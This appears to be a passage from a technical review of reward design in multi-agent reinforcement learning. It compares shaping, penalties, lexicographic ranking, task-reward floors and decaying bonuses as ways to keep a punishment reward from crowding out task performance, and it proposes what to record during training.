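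They tested this in a short game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents earn 10 points if they then pick the same action and lose 10 otherwise. Each version ran 100 times for 100,000 episodes.

| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching actions in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that favour matching | Matching actions in 100% of cases |
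| Potentials that favour a mismatch | The safe route |
| Flat bonuses, including 30 points for a mismatch | Mismatched actions |

With badly chosen potentials, the agents never settled on the best outcome. But they still ended up in one of the game's original equilibria, because they lost any points gained by entering the mismatch state when they left it. The flat bonus created a new equilibrium, because a mismatch now brought 20 points (the 30-point bonus less the loss of 10), while matching brought only 10. A punishment bonus can also create a new equilibrium if punishing everyone becomes an agent's best response when the rest of the group does the same.

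Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to groups of independent learners. Potential-based shaping can therefore raise an agent's initial value estimate for a promising situation, but it does not give the agent a new goal.

Potential-based rewards can speed up learning but cannot create a reason to punish, because they preserve every equilibrium of the original game. In the public goods game, one such equilibrium is that nobody contributes and nobody gives up reward to punish, since no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

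Shaping rewards could help in a game such as Stag Hunt, which already has a cooperative equilibrium that agents often miss. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if agents remember past rounds and can retaliate. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Babes and colleagues, in which an agent with shaping led an agent without it to a pair of policies with a higher average reward.

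Even where the theorem applies, agents may fail to learn the best policy. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) reports that methods with this guarantee often perform worse than training on the added reward.

### Penalties that are meant to remove equilibria

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, compares a system of penalties to potential-based shaping but relies on the penalties to do what such shaping cannot. In this system, a supervisor watches a group of agents for rule violations and estimates each agent's share of the responsibility, $\rho_i$. It then changes the reward of the most responsible agents by

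$$\Delta r_i = -\lambda\rho_i$$

at each of the next 25 steps, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Alqithami argues that harmful equilibria disappear because the penalties make them strictly worse than the alternatives.

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem implies that potential-based rewards could never have this effect. The penalties could have it only because they are not potential-based. An agent loses $25\lambda\rho_i$ points in total and does not regain them at any later step. The comparison with shaping is therefore mistaken, and shaping's guarantee does not apply to the penalties. A designer who uses such penalties has to check separately that they do not discourage useful work.

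The experiments also provide little evidence that the penalties worked. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and an excessive request counts as a violation. The table shows the violation rate for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, alone and with parts of the system added. A "policy patch" directly restricts the actions an agent can take.

| Number of agents | PPO alone | With penalties only | With patches only | Full system |
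|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

The patches account for essentially all of the improvement, although Alqithami credits the penalties in the conclusion. Each episode lasted only 2,000 steps, which may have been too short for agents to learn from a change in reward. The supervisor receives no reward for imposing a penalty, so the experiment does not test whether such a reward would distract it from its task.

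### Ranking the task above punishment

A designer can also keep the two rewards separate. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a simulated taxi with two value functions, one that estimates future reward and one that estimates future rule violations. The taxi chooses actions by lexicographic selection, which means that at each step it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

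In Alcaraz's example, the taxi can stop illegally on the road to pick up a customer, which earns 100 points but counts as one violation. It can also drive to a nearby parking spot at the speed limit, which earns 60 points and breaks no rule. It chooses the parking spot. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, it would need to exceed 40 points to produce the same choice. Alcaraz warns that when rewards have no upper limit, an agent may always find one large enough to justify a violation.

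In a small grid world, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a rule. But in a variant, it learned to wait until evening, when an exception for late journeys allowed it to speed. A fixed ranking does not stop an agent from exploiting exceptions in the rules.

Alcaraz ranks norms above reward. If a designer used that ranking here and treated every failure to punish as a violation, an agent would punish whenever it could, however much food it missed. The reverse ranking would protect the task, because the agent would first narrow its choices to the actions with the highest expected task reward and use the punishment reward only to choose among them. The invented values below show the difference.

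| Action | Expected task reward | Expected punishment reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Punish | 9.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

When an agent must choose between eating and punishing, it punishes if it adds the two rewards or ranks punishment first, and eats if it ranks the task first. An agent that ranks the task first would punish only if it lost no task reward by doing so, which is rare when punishing takes a step or a point. This order prevents the punishment reward from displacing the task, but it also prevents that reward from getting an agent to make a sacrifice for the group.

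Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant version, which keeps every action within a margin $\delta$ of the best. With a margin of 0.3 for task reward, the agent in the table would keep both eating and punishing, and then choose to punish. The margin is the most task reward it will give up in one decision. However, it can give up that much at every step. If its estimates describe the best task policy, its total loss can reach

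$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

or 30 points at a discount factor of 0.99, three times the entire task reward in the example. To keep the loss below 1 point, the designer would need a margin of 0.01, which is too small to allow the punishment in the table.

A designer could also use a ranking with three levels, putting the avoidance of misdirected punishment first, the task second and the reward for correct punishment last. No bonus could then lead an agent to punish another it knew to be innocent, but the agent would need a reliable way to recognise offenders. Alcaraz's experiments had only one agent, a taxi, so they do not show how a group of such agents would behave.

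### Keeping the task reward above a floor

A less rigid approach is to let an agent pursue the added reward as long as it still does well enough at the task. Let $J_E(\pi)$ be the environment reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn, and $J_P(\pi)$ its expected reward for punishing. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_E(\pi)+J_P(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)\ge J_{\min}.$$

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies a strict version of this constraint to curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The floor is the most an agent could earn from the task. This maximum isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it from the performance of a second policy trained on the task reward alone.

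The algorithm multiplies the task reward by $1+\alpha$. It raises $\alpha$ when the agent earns less from the task than the second policy does, and lowers it when the agent earns more. In the earlier example with a bonus of 1 point, an agent earned 0.33 points per step by punishing and 0.20 by eating apples. Eating would become the better choice once $\alpha$ passed about 0.67. The algorithm can find this break-even point during training, so the designer doesn't need to know how long a punishment takes.

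Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games by the probability that a run with one method outscored a run with another. A fixed curiosity bonus outscored training on the task alone with probability 0.49, so on average it made no difference. With the constraint, the probability was 0.65. In a simpler navigation game, objects that kept changing position drew agents with the fixed bonus away from the goal, and the constraint prevented this.

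Lee and colleagues use a different floor, requiring the agent to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained only on the added reward. They tested the method on simulated robotics tasks, with added rewards designed to guide the robot towards success. They report that it outperformed standard training on those rewards and reached expert-level results even with rewards written by non-experts. This floor would be a poor choice for a punishment bonus, because an agent trained only to punish may earn almost nothing from the task, and the constraint would then allow the agent to neglect the task almost completely.

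*CIM* (2022), a method for continuous control tasks, divides the added reward by a multiplier that grows while the task return is below a target. At a multiplier of 4, the added reward counts for a quarter of its normal value. If a reward for punishing were scaled this way, an agent that neglected the task to punish others would earn less and less for punishing.

In a group, the designer must also decide whether the floor applies to each agent's reward or to the group's total. If each agent had to earn at least as much as it could by acting selfishly, the floor would rule out any punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward overall, because the best selfish policy is to let others do the punishing. A floor on the group's total reward would let one agent give up some reward if the others gained enough as a result.

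The natural floor for the group is what the same learners earn without the punishment reward. The test for crowding out is whether the group falls below that level, so a group that stays above the floor cannot show it. In Stag-Hunt, this floor would have required LPOLA agents to catch at least as much as the independent learners did. In the public goods game, the floor would be zero and would have no effect.

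This approach requires the designer to train a second group without the reward for punishing, because a single selfish agent placed among punishers would not give the right comparison. It also requires knowing every agent's reward, which Vinitsky and colleagues wanted to keep private. Also, a constraint only changes what the agents are trying to maximise, and they may still fail to learn a policy that meets it.

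### Shrinking the bonus over training

The simplest way to limit an added reward is to phase it out. Chen and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus that shrank linearly during training. It did better than a constant bonus, but their constrained method beat it with a probability of 0.59. The constrained method gave the task more weight as training progressed in most games, but less weight near the end in some, adjustments that a fixed schedule cannot make.

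Phasing out a punishment bonus is riskier than phasing out a curiosity bonus. An agent that has found a route to the goal can keep using it after the curiosity bonus is gone, but deterrence lasts only as long as potential offenders expect to be punished. If the bonus falls below the reward an agent gives up by punishing, each agent again does best to leave punishment to the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Dasgupta and Musolesi, for example, every population cooperated when punishers gained a few points on balance and defected when they lost a few. If a designer gradually lowered the reward for punishing until it lost points, agents that had already learned to cooperate might continue for a while, because they would rarely punish and so would rarely discover the change. But once some agents tried defecting again, the others would have no incentive to stop them.

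It would be safer to reduce the bonus until it is just above the reward an agent loses by punishing, and keep it there. A designer could remove it altogether only if agents had some other reason to punish. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, for instance, agents have such a reason because a frozen rival leaves more food for others. But Vinitsky and colleagues kept the bonus throughout training, so their results do not show whether the norm would have survived without it.

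Nobody appears to have tested a task-first ranking, a task-reward floor or a shrinking bonus on agents that earn a reward for punishing one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method could work for other added rewards, because nothing in it is specific to curiosity. But their experiments, like those of Lee and colleagues, use single agents whose surroundings do not learn. In a group, changing one agent's bonus also changes how often the others are punished, and so what they learn to do.

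### What to record during training

Whichever method a designer uses, they should record the environment reward separately from the bonus. In their cooking experiments, Urgun and Gungor log each part of the added reward under its own name and choose between reward designs by task return alone. For punishment, the designer should also record fines separately, to show whether a drop in the total came from agents working less or fining each other more. A direct count of the work, such as coins collected or waste removed, is useful in games like the Coin Game, where selfish collectors and idle agents both score zero.

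The number of punishments per episode shows whether enforcement declines as behaviour improves. The designer should also record the share of punishments that are misdirected, using a definition of an offence that the agents cannot influence. A CNM classifier does not meet this condition, because it learns from the agents' own punishments and can end up labelling everyone an offender.

The share of punishments that are misdirected can mislead when offences become rare. Suppose agents punish 95 offenders per episode and hit 5 innocent agents by accident, a share of 5 per cent. If offences later fall until agents punish only 5 offenders per episode, the share rises to 50 per cent, although agents still make only 5 mistakes. Dividing the number of mistakes by the number of encounters with innocent agents avoids this problem.

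Urgun and Gungor also describe a test that can reveal a bad incentive before a full training run. They take a recorded state from the cooking game, replay it once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compare the rewards. If the chef earns more for starting a worthless soup than for doing nothing, the reward needs checking. In three cooperative tasks, a language model revised the rewards, and task return was higher when it had such measurements than when it did not.

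The same test would suit a punishment bonus. A designer could replay encounters with offenders and with innocent agents, and check that punishing increases the agent's immediate reward only when the target is an offender. With CNM, the test would be worth repeating throughout training, because the classifier changes which punishments earn the bonus. The test covers only the immediate reward, so it would not reveal that an agent had given up a better opportunity elsewhere.

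The most important comparison tests for crowding out by repeating the training with the bonus set to zero. Agents in this run should still be able to punish and should receive the same information, including any prediction of what the group punishes. For a transfer like LPOLA's, the designer can run one version in which the target is still fined but the punisher receives nothing, and another with no fines. If agents work normally only when there are no fines, the fines are deterring useful work.
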